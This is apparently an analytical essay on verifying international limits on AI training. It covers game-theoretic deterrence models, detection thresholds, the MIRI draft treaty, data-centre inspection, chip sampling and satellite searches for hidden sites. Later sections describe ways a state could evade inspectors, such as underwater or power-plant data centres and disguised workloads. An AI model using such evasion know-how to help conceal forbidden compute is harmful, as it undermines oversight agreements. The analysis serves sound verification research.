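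Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, is a trust dilemma. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but conclude from it that the United States should not race. Nuclear-armed rivals would have reason to attack the project before it finished. AI strong enough to defeat any army would also be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A government that understood these dangers would race only if it expected its rival to, so an agreement not to race would need little enforcement, and verification "could be far from perfect".

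In RAND's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (RAND's table swaps these last two figures, which does not match the game described.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back as long as it sees at least a one in nine chance that its rival is doing the same, so it could be almost 90% sure that the rival was cheating and still stay in the agreement.

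Another of their examples has the opposite result. The United States is 90% sure that it could control superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it regards a Chinese victory as just as bad as a loss of control. Racing therefore carries a 10% risk of disaster and holding back a 20% risk, so the United States races. It would hold back only if very good monitoring lowered its estimate of the chance that China would build superintelligence to below 10%.

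This is also a trust dilemma, because the United States would hold back if it were sure China would too. Winning the race is worth only a fifth as much as peace in the first example, and 90% as much in the second. How good verification has to be therefore depends on how much worse than peace each government thinks winning would be, and not only on whether the race is a trust dilemma.

Sytsma and Moon's model allows for both views. They found that a state is partly deterred by the catastrophic risk it would share if it cheated, but that only detection deters a state whose sole aim is to reach AGI first. In the table above, a loss of 1 from the shared risk reduces the gain from accelerating from 2 to 1. If the cheat would lose 4 by being caught, the detection probability needed to deter it falls from 33% to 20%, but monitoring is still needed.

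The government that might cheat also has to feel this fear itself. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and list this among their model's limitations. If one government puts c at 3 and the other at 1, the first needs only reassurance, while the second must expect to be caught. Neither can be sure which kind of rival it faces, so a cautious negotiator would design the monitoring for a government that does not believe in the danger.

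### When fear protects the cheat

Fear of catastrophe can also weaken the threat of punishment. Gan (2026) shows this in *Agreements Have a Clock* with a model of two countries that agree to pause AI development. If one country secretly continues and the other finds out in time, the second country can restart its own programme or keep waiting. Restarting recovers some of its position but makes catastrophe more likely.

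Gan first assumes mild risks, a 20% chance of catastrophe if one country advances and 40% if both do. At these risks, restarting is better than waiting, so the threat to restart is credible. Gan then turns to the scenario used in the rest of the paper, where racing from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. Here the leading country would rather wait than restart, even after catching its rival cheating. The rival knows this, so "no monitoring can deter" it. After about six months of safety research during the pause, the risk of a race falls enough for the threat to work.

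Iklé's question about what follows detection is therefore especially important for AI. The more dangerous a race looks, the less believable it is that an honest state would respond to cheating by racing too. The same danger also discourages cheating, which partly offsets this problem, but a reckless cheat still has an advantage over a cautious victim. Parties to a training limit would need responses that do not increase the danger, such as sanctions or cuts to chip supplies.

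*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, has a more pessimistic starting point. In its simplest game between the United States and China, cooperation yields the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen the outcome. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

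Monitoring can reduce the pressure to deploy AGI early even where nobody intends to cheat. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), part of that pressure comes from uncertainty about a rival's progress. If reliable monitoring shows that the rival is a long way from being able to deploy AGI, the leader can wait and put safety first. Monitoring that showed a rival close behind would presumably increase the pressure.

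### Detection when little time is left

Sytsma and Moon also found that verification becomes less effective as rivals come to believe AGI is near, because less time remains to punish cheating. A simple calculation, which is not theirs, shows how quickly this can happen.

Suppose that AGI arrives at the end of each period with probability h. A state gains g in every period in which it cheats, and the monitors notice with probability d. From the next period on, the other state makes the cheat lose v per period, until AGI arrives and punishment ends. The cheat suffers the first period of punishment with probability 1 − h, the second with probability (1 − h)², and so on. These add up to an average of (1 − h)/h periods. Cheating does not pay when the expected punishment, d × v × (1 − h)/h, is at least g, which is to say when

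d ≥ (g/v) × h/(1 − h).

The table uses three-month periods. It shows the detection probability required per quarter if the cheat loses as much from a quarter of punishment as it gains from a quarter of cheating, and if it loses four times as much.

| Chance of AGI per quarter | Average wait for AGI | Average quarters of punishment | Detection needed, v = g | Detection needed, v = 4g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
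| 5% | 5 years | 19 | 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 15 months | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 6 months | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 80% | 4 months | 0.25 | impossible | 100% |

If the punishment for cheating equals the gain, monitors need to detect only one violation in twenty each quarter when AGI seems five years away. When AGI seems six months away, they need to detect every violation within the quarter, and if it seems any closer, no monitoring is good enough. Harsher punishment lets monitoring work closer to AGI, but there is still a point at which it fails. The relevant h is the cheat's own estimate, so a government that wrongly believes AGI is close will cheat just as if it were right.

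When d is exactly at the required level, the monitors' chance of catching a persistent cheat before AGI arrives is g/(g + v), the same as in the cheat's original calculation. If gain and loss are equal, this is 50% in every row of the table where deterrence is possible. As AGI approaches, the total chance of detection needed to deter cheating stays the same, but the monitors have less time to achieve it.

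The calculation probably understates the required detection probability, because it assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive each quarter whatever the states do. If the injured state punishes the cheat by racing, AGI will probably arrive sooner and cut the punishment short. For example, if the chance of AGI is 5% per quarter under the limit and 20% once both states race, the average punishment lasts 4.75 quarters instead of 19, and the required detection probability rises from 5% to 21%. A limit that delays AGI is easier to enforce, because it lengthens the period in which punishment is possible.

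A country may still gain by cheating even if its rival finds out immediately. In a repeated version of Abraham and colleagues' game, each country sees what the other did in the previous round, and both race permanently after either one accelerates. Suppose that A, B, x and c are 10, 2, 25% and 1, as before. In each round without AGI, each country earns 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 5 if it alone accelerates. Cooperation then lasts only if the chance of AGI in each round is below about 38%. Above that, a country gains more from accelerating alone for one round than it loses from the end of cooperation.

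Deterrence also depends on the length of the round. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on AI chips that can enforce or prove compliance with rules, near-real-time verification would leave a cheat perhaps only hours to complete a decisive action. Daily monitoring also keeps deterrence possible until much later. If the chance of AGI is 50% per quarter and the loss from punishment equals the gain from cheating, monitors need only about a 0.8% chance per day of noticing a violation, which adds up to 50% over the quarter. If the chance of AGI is 80% per quarter, where deterrence was impossible with quarterly rounds, they need about an 81% chance over the quarter. But the other side also has to respond within a day, and the six-year argument over the Krasnoyarsk radar suggests that governments may not act that quickly.

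### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Gan's model shows that the time a cheater needs to catch up can shrink even when nobody is getting closer to AGI. Two countries stop developing more capable models when the leader is six months ahead, but their stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. A follower that secretly resumed work at the start of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it began two years later, the extra chips would let it catch up in less than six months, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

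In Gan's main example, a country that breaks the pause ends up 0.7 better off than if it had complied, or 1.5 worse off if it is caught in time. The monitors therefore need about a 32% chance (0.7/2.2) of finding a violation before the follower catches up. At the start of the pause, they can take 31 months on average to find a violation and still have that chance, but after two years they can take only 15. In the model, monitoring costs the countries more than the pause is worth to them after about 19 months, so they give up the agreement.

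These dates come from invented payoffs and costs, and Gan does not present them as forecasts. The direction in which they move when the assumptions change is more informative. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until about month 32, but if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. A two-month delay between discovery and response moves the end of cooperation from month 19 to month 11. A follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring at the start.

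If the stock of chips doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends sooner, at about month 11. An agreement to cap training runs would therefore be easier to police if it also slowed the accumulation of chips. Otherwise, monitors who were good enough in the first year might be inadequate in the third, and negotiators would have to set a detection standard that tightened over time.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a cheat, but it would hardly reassure an honest rival, because 68% of violations would go undetected. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when a decisive advantage is at stake, enforcement would have to be very strong and possibly sensitive to fairly small deviations.

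### Penalties that outlast AGI

Sytsma and Moon think only measures "tied to post-AGI outcomes" may still deter cheating when too little time remains for ordinary punishment. States would agree in advance that their conduct before AGI will affect what each receives afterwards. For example, they might guarantee a share of the economic benefits to each state that kept to the limit and withhold it from any state caught cheating.

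Such a penalty changes the calculation above. Let W be the loss that a state caught cheating would suffer after AGI arrives, and r the chance, as the cheat sees it, that anybody could impose it. Cheating does not pay when

d ≥ g / (v(1 − h)/h + rW).

Suppose that g and v are both 1 and W is 10. If r is 25%, the required detection probability is 29% when the chance of AGI is 50% per quarter, and 36% when it is 80%. Without the penalty, detection had to be certain at a 50% chance of AGI, and no detection probability was high enough at 80%. If r is only 5%, the required probability is 67% at a 50% chance of AGI, and at 80% the state cheats whatever the monitors do. The penalty also makes late evidence useful, because inspectors who went through a state's records after AGI arrived could still expose earlier cheating.

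The value of r depends on who reaches AGI first. The honest state can easily withhold benefits from the cheat if it wins, but a cheat that wins may be too powerful for anyone to penalise. In Abraham and colleagues' game with x at 25%, a country that accelerates alone wins three times in four, so r would be at most 25%. The penalty is therefore weakest against the most damaging cheating, because a cheat that was almost certain to win would face almost no risk of being penalised.

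Rewards face a similar problem, because the winner has to hand them over. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related promise by the United States not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other states. It identifies two obstacles. First, AI could shift power so far that today's incentives no longer matter. For example, a sum of money large enough to guarantee a promise now might seem trivial after massive economic growth. Second, intentions can change as new leaders take office or as current leaders discover how much they could get away with. Public promises do not help much, since voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary when their own country benefits.

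Patell and Guest think that "foreclosure guarantees", which make it difficult or impossible for a state to break its promise later even if it wants to, might work better. They concede that credibility is hard to achieve if everyone is certain that one country will gain overwhelming power. It is easier if rivals are unsure whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, or expect the advantage to be temporary. Threats of penalties are also more credible under these conditions, because a state that might need trade partners and allies after AGI has to take them seriously, even if it expects to win.

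States would have to make such an agreement early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that the United States and China could both gain by promising to respect each other's sovereignty and share the benefits, whichever of them wins. A state would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it, but once it has won, it has no reason to share. Sytsma and Moon also advise states to develop these measures while ordinary punishment can still back them up. Because the agreement insures against losing, a government that already thinks it is winning, as Trump's did in September, has less reason to sign.

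## The MIRI draft agreement: checking declared data centres

RAND advises licensing AI developers and auditing their data centres, but leaves open what inspectors would do inside them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at MIRI tried to work this out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a draft treaty of 15 articles. They write that they are not policymakers and that their numbers are best guesses, but the draft is specific enough to examine closely.

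### What the draft would require

The draft agreement aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first two members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections.

No training run could exceed 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so nobody could legally repeat its training. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would first see the code and the data. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Further training of existing models would have a stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP, because 50 to 100 existing models are already above the main threshold and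 anyone can download many of them.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold low partly to leave room for better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years from now 16 chips could do what takes 144 today. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would count as a "covered chip cluster". Within 120 days, states would have to register these clusters by location and, where possible, serial number, and gather them in monitored sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners. Small clusters might have to move into larger centres, where their owners would use them remotely. States would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip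 would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

The figure of 16 follows from the training thresholds. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. The owner of a legal, unregistered cluster could therefore reach the lower threshold fairly easily, but would need years to reach the upper one.

A state that suspects a site can request a challenge inspection. The host then has to open the site within 24 hours, and each state must accept up to 20 such inspections a year. But the Executive Council has to approve every request by consensus, and while it consists of the United States and China, either can veto an inspection on its own territory. In the test ban talks of the 1970s, American officials dealt with a similar problem by treating an unexplained refusal as evidence. The MIRI draft attaches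 no such consequence to a veto, but it lets the two countries run their own intelligence efforts alongside the joint inspections and act on what they find.

An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council can then demand closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. In an emergency, a state can take protective actions without waiting for the council, which reviews them afterwards.

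Five days could be fast enough for the complaints procedure to interrupt a forbidden run on 1,000 H100s, which by the draft's figures need about 12 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 10,000 H100s need little more than one day and 100,000 need less than three hours, so a run on the largest clusters would be over before the accused state had acknowledged the complaint. For those sites, the draft relies on continuous monitoring.

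### How inspectors could tell that a site is not training

According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors at a known data centre have to check that the operator's declarations are true and that the declared work accounts for everything the chips did. An operator who is training in secret can fail either check.

Inspectors would start by counting chips. They would compare serial numbers with the register, seal the equipment and install cameras, so that nobody could add or remove chips unnoticed. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in this way at nuclear sites. The chip count also gives an upper limit on how much computation the site could have done.

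The operator then declares which models the chips ran, on what data and for how long. At a compliant site, most of this work would be inference, which the draft allows.

To test the declaration, inspectors pick some of the declared jobs at random and rerun them on computers that both sides trust. If the results match, the jobs probably took place as declared. One obstacle has been that AI chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so a cheat could blame the chips for any mismatch. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives identical results down to the last bit, provided the inspector knows certain details of how the job originally ran.

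Re-running a job shows that it took place, but the chips may also have done other work. A power meter on the supply line can help detect that work, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much energy operations use. But the energy per operation depends on the data and the chip's settings, both of which the operator controls, so the same reading could come from a few high-energy operations or many low-energy ones.

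In the worst case, the power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity for the declared kind of work. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some kinds of operation faster than others. With a less extreme schedule, the hidden work was still at least 41%. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also re-run the declared work under matching conditions and the operator had to accept further restrictions.

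At a site with 100,000 H100s, 5.9% is equivalent to 5,900 chips, which at full speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days and 10^26 in more than six months. The same meter could therefore be nearly good enough for an agreement with a high threshold but far from good enough for MIRI's. Kimpson and colleagues tested an older Nvidia chip, the A100, so the percentage may differ for newer ones.

Network traffic can also help inspectors distinguish training from inference, because training with the algorithms of 2025 needs much more communication between chips. Devices on the network cables could record the traffic, and inspectors could check whether it fits the declaration. They could also require slow cables, which would still let the chips serve users but make large-scale training impractical. Slow cables are available now and easy to inspect, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*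 (2026) warns that developers are learning to train with less communication, which would make this restriction less effective.

Finally, chips could report on their own activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) presents a program that uses data from the chips to look for hidden training and is meant to protect the privacy of operators who follow the rules. But the operator physically controls the chips. Kimpson and colleagues point out that reliable reports would need tamper-resistant hardware and software that do not yet exist. They add that existing programs of this kind become less accurate when an operator disguises the work.

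If none of this satisfies the inspectors, the draft requires the operator to switch the chips off. That is much easier to check, since a data centre that draws almost no power is not training anything.

| Check | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, seals and cameras | Which chips are on site | The IAEA uses seals and cameras at nuclear sites |
| Switching chips off | That nothing is running | Possible now |
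| Slow links between chips | That large-scale training is impractical | Possible now, but likely to lose value |
| Power meters | An upper limit on total work | Meters exist, but the limit is loose |
| Re-running declared inference | That declared jobs took place | Technically possible, but needs computers that both sides trust |
| Recording network traffic | Whether traffic fits the declaration | Needs devices that both sides have vetted |
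| Reports from the chips | What each chip did | Two to five years from secure use, by MIRI's estimate |

Until the last few are ready, Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with permanent access to the sites. This has a domestic precedent in the United States, where the nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial power plant. A government would find it much harder to accept foreign inspectors in a data centre that also serves its armed forces.

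### Checking a random sample of chips

Inspectors can learn a lot by checking a few hundred chips in a data centre that has 100,000, which is too many to take apart. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that relies on this kind of sampling. (Chinchilla is a language model that Google's DeepMind trained in 2022.) At random moments, each chip would save a digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep a record of every training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then choose chips at random, read the fingerprints, and ask for the training record that produced each one. They would test the record by repeating parts of the training, because repeating all of it would take as much computing as the original run.

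Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run. If an operator misuses 1% of its chips, the chance that a random sample of n chips includes none of the misused ones is about 0.99^n. For 230 chips this is about 10%, so inspectors have a 90% chance of finding at least one misused chip. Checking 460 chips raises that chance to 99%. These sample sizes are almost the same whether the operator owns 10,000 chips or a million. Inspectors can also announce how many chips they will check, since a cheat gains little from knowing the number without knowing which chips the inspectors will choose.

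The share of misused chips matters much more. If it is 0.1%, inspectors need to check about 2,300 chips. A forbidden run of a given size is therefore harder to find in a larger stock, because it uses a smaller share of the chips. Shavit gives the example of PaLM, a Google model that took about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which 82 H100s could do in a year. To have a 90% chance of catching such a run within a month of its end, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 chips a year in a stock of 100,000, and about 300,000 a year in a stock of ten million.

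Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could find a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. The estimate assumes that each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year and that the world has ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. At MIRI's threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 2,300 inspectors. That would be a large organisation, but governments could afford it.

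A large, fast run would be easier to detect but harder to stop. Suppose an operator uses 100,000 H100s to train to twice MIRI's threshold. The half of the run above the threshold takes less than three hours. If each chip saves a fingerprint every ten days on average, as Shavit assumes, about 1.2% of the chips will save one during those hours, and inspectors need to check only about 200 chips for a 90% chance of finding one. But by then the training will have finished. Sampling is therefore best suited to slow runs on a small share of the chips, and large clusters also need continuous monitoring.

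The scheme also depends on chips saving accurate fingerprints. Shavit assumes that a government could defeat a chip's protections only by causing physical damage that inspectors would notice when they examined the chip. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. Some chips do scientific work unrelated to AI, such as climate modelling, and Shavit concedes that some of these would need exemptions until inspectors can reliably tell that work from AI work. Like the IAEA's calculations in Iraq, Shavit's do not cover undeclared sites.

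### Six layers and their shared weak points

Since any of these checks may fail, Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six layers: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself. The three that rely on people could start soonest. The three technical ones will probably be possible to evade until engineers make substantial progress.

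Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent" but do not estimate how likely each is to work. If each had a 50% chance of catching a given violation, regardless of whether the others caught it, the chance that all six would miss it would be 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. Together they would catch it about 98% of the time, which is more than the 75% that the honest state needed in the earlier example.

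But the layers would not be fully independent. Whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the same employees, so a government that gave the secret work to a few loyal people would weaken both. The network devices and the power sensors would probably rely on similar trusted computers to analyse their data. If the three technical layers succeed or fail together, and so do whistleblower programmes and interviews, there are only three independent layers, and the chance of detection falls to 87.5%. If there is also a 20% chance that a cheat can defeat all six layers at once, for example by corrupting the register of chips, the chance of detection cannot exceed 80%, no matter how many layers inspectors add.

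More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of six independent layers has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26%. Inspectors could instead wait for two layers to agree before accusing anyone, which would cut false alarms to about 3% and detection to 89%. For most purposes that would be a good trade, since false alarms weaken deterrence. A single alarm could still lead inspectors to look more closely.

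### Training spread over many small groups of chips

The draft's register leaves out groups of chips below the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, so a cheat could in principle train a model across many such groups. The draft forbids this, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) says the ban would be hard to enforce. The owner of one small group could deny that it was part of a larger operation.

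MIRI studied the problem with a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to larger scales, then changed the definition of a covered cluster. A group of chips now also has to be registered if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model on unregistered groups of chips and means that five times as many groups are needed.

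The higher cost would probably not deter a government that expected to gain a decisive advantage. The number of groups is a bigger obstacle. MIRI thinks such a project would need tens of thousands of them, each visited by technicians, and that somebody would probably report it. The government would also have to obtain its chips without the states that track them noticing. MIRI concludes that secrecy would be "highly unlikely", though it is assessing its own proposal, and the simulator covers scales that nobody has tried.

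*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) similarly rates tracking chips, whistleblower programmes, limits on unregistered hardware, and ordinary intelligence and police work as the most effective measures. It expects monitoring internet traffic to be of little use against a determined developer. Of the six layers, the three technical ones work only at sites where inspectors have installed them, so at most three could detect a hidden network. With a 50% chance each, those three would catch it 87.5% of the time if they were independent, or 75% if whistleblower programmes and interviews failed together.

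The gap may also widen. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to ten billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on computers spread across continents. These models are small, and it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier. If they keep improving, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. To prevent this, the draft would ban research on distributed training that would help developers avoid monitored sites. This ban would be harder to verify than a limit on chips, because a few researchers with ordinary computers could break it.

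### How fear of spying can raise the standard

Each of these checks could also reveal things that inspectors do not need to know. For example, Daley writes that a series of simple compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing supply is. A government also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems could extract from data the rival collects today.

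Daley argues that this can start a feedback loop. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, politicians and security agencies whose support the agreement needs cite this doubt and demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology does not necessarily help, because the tools that find violations in the data can also find secrets. Coe and Vaynman had already described the conflict between transparency and security, but Daley adds that each side's reaction can make it worse.

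The MIRI draft could easily set off this loop. Operators of medium-sized training runs would have to show inspectors all their code and data, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. To make this more acceptable, the draft allows fewer foreign inspectors and more automated checks at sites sensitive for national security. But a government that wanted to train in secret at a declared site would probably choose one of those. In the version they presented at a conference in 2026, Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's risks, but argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

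Engineers are working on checks that would reveal much less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a hash and a time for all data that enters or leaves a data centre. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, but it is practically impossible to reconstruct the file from the hash or to find a different file with the same hash. Inspectors could therefore keep the hashes while the operator kept the data. Later, they would choose some periods at random, and the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the hashes. Shavit's scheme similarly uses hashes to let an operator commit to a training record without handing it over.

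If this works, it weakens the loop at its first step, because a state that does not have to show its secrets has less reason to refuse access. Daley wants all monitoring to have what he calls "filterability", meaning that the inspected state can itself check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have already reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley thinks it is still a conjecture that filterability could hold up when frontier AI is monitored against a hostile state. Some information would leak in any case, and a rival could combine the inspectors' findings with satellite images, job advertisements and its own spying.

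Hashes also cannot determine how much remaining doubt a government should accept. To address this, Daley recommends that the two countries jointly test monitoring methods before negotiating, as scientists did for the test ban but in much shorter cycles, and publish the results with their margins of error. The measurements by Kimpson and colleagues are a small example of what such tests could produce. If both governments accepted the 5.9% figure, they could debate whether that much hidden computation was tolerable instead of whether power meters were useful.

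## How small a hidden data centre can be found

Inspectors can seal chips, meter power and re-run jobs only at sites they know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, ask how monitors would find the others. They sorted the measures in eight proposals for AI agreements, including MIRI's, by the task each one serves, then examined whether each task stays feasible as the forbidden training run gets smaller.

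### Three tasks

An agreement that works by controlling hardware has to keep monitored chips from doing forbidden work, ensure that new chips go to monitored sites, and find chips that states have hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the first two tasks to remain feasible even under a low compute threshold. Inspectors monitor chips individually, so a smaller forbidden run does not by itself weaken their checks, and they can demand that the operator shut the site down if doubts remain. New chips all come from a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from factory to data centre, and governments could halt production as a last resort.

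Hidden sites get harder to find as the threshold falls, because a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building and more buildings resemble it. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites will fail first, in which case "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". The eight proposals nevertheless concentrate on monitoring known chips. Tracking new chips successfully would help the search, because monitors would then have to find only what a state had hidden before the agreement began.

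### What a site gives away

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the signs of this heat and its removal weaken as a site shrinks. Their data-centre counts come from a 2023 estimate that probably misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power draw | Typical cooling equipment | What it resembles |
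|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 known data centres, plus smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or concrete pad | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus millions of mid-sized businesses |

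The largest of these sites needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor, so it has to shed about 5 kilowatts per square metre, roughly five times the heat of full midday sun. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW, and most buildings that have them are much larger than this site. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings with more than 18,500 square metres of floor have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of large cooling towers is therefore unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

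A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the kind of air conditioning that 43% of American commercial buildings have.

Electricity records can help because a data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power day and night. But so do cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. The records also belong to utilities in the country under suspicion, and an operator hiding a data centre can stay out of them by generating its own power.

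The number of similar buildings matters because inspections are scarce. Suppose a test wrongly flags one innocent building in a thousand. It would produce about one false lead among 1,000 sites that each draw 10 MW, but about 1,000 among a million businesses that each draw 100 kW. MIRI's draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year in each state, so checking all 1,000 would take about 50 years.

The smallest site that monitors can detect also holds more H100-equivalents as chips improve, because an H100-equivalent measures computing power and not electricity. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the largest known AI data centre has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and that the largest sites are approaching a gigawatt. Those figures imply about two thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent, compared with one kilowatt in Koopmanschap and Barten's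 figures. A 10 MW site with chips that efficient could hold about 15,000 H100-equivalents.

### What satellites have found

Analysts cannot see the chips in a data centre, so they look for the equipment around it. Epoch AI relies on cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* distinguishes cooling towers, which have large round fans, from diesel generators, which appear as thin rectangles in rows along the walls. It mainly covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres, where these signs are less clear. The signs also vary by country. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, operators may put substations indoors because of the heat.

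Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that satellites can find sites down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents comes largely from a test of a computer program. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote the program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test therefore cannot show where between 3.2 and 10 MW the program begins to fail. A small sample also leaves doubt about the larger sites. For instance, even if the program had found 20 out of 20, it could still miss up to 14% of such sites (at 95% confidence).

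Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But no one in the test was trying to hide.

Public records add to what satellites can find. Epoch AI has used permits, company documents and images to locate sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has linked 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but a hidden stock of perhaps a million could still exist. Some sites are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI said that many sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute".

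### Hiding on purpose

Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden data centre of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state concealed its sites. They say one with 100,000 would be difficult to hide, and that their estimate is very uncertain.

A data centre's heat is hard to hide in principle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day because their chips run constantly. It estimates that infrared satellites would be ready within a year, but says it will probably be hard to tell AI data centres from others in satellite images. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) also describes infrared images as promising, but lists ways to defeat them. A violator could build underground, pump the heat into a large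 body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant, where both the heat and the electricity use would look normal.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed that would draw an estimated 150 MW, including servers and network switches. At a depth of about 35 metres, an ordinary coastal current would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its temperature naturally varies, so satellites would probably miss the cluster. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it.

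Repairs are the main obstacle to running a hidden data centre underwater. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Many faults in such clusters need somebody to unplug a part or clean a connector. An underwater operator would need a great deal of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which satellites could see. The builders would also need a ship able to lay heavy power cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 such ships exist.

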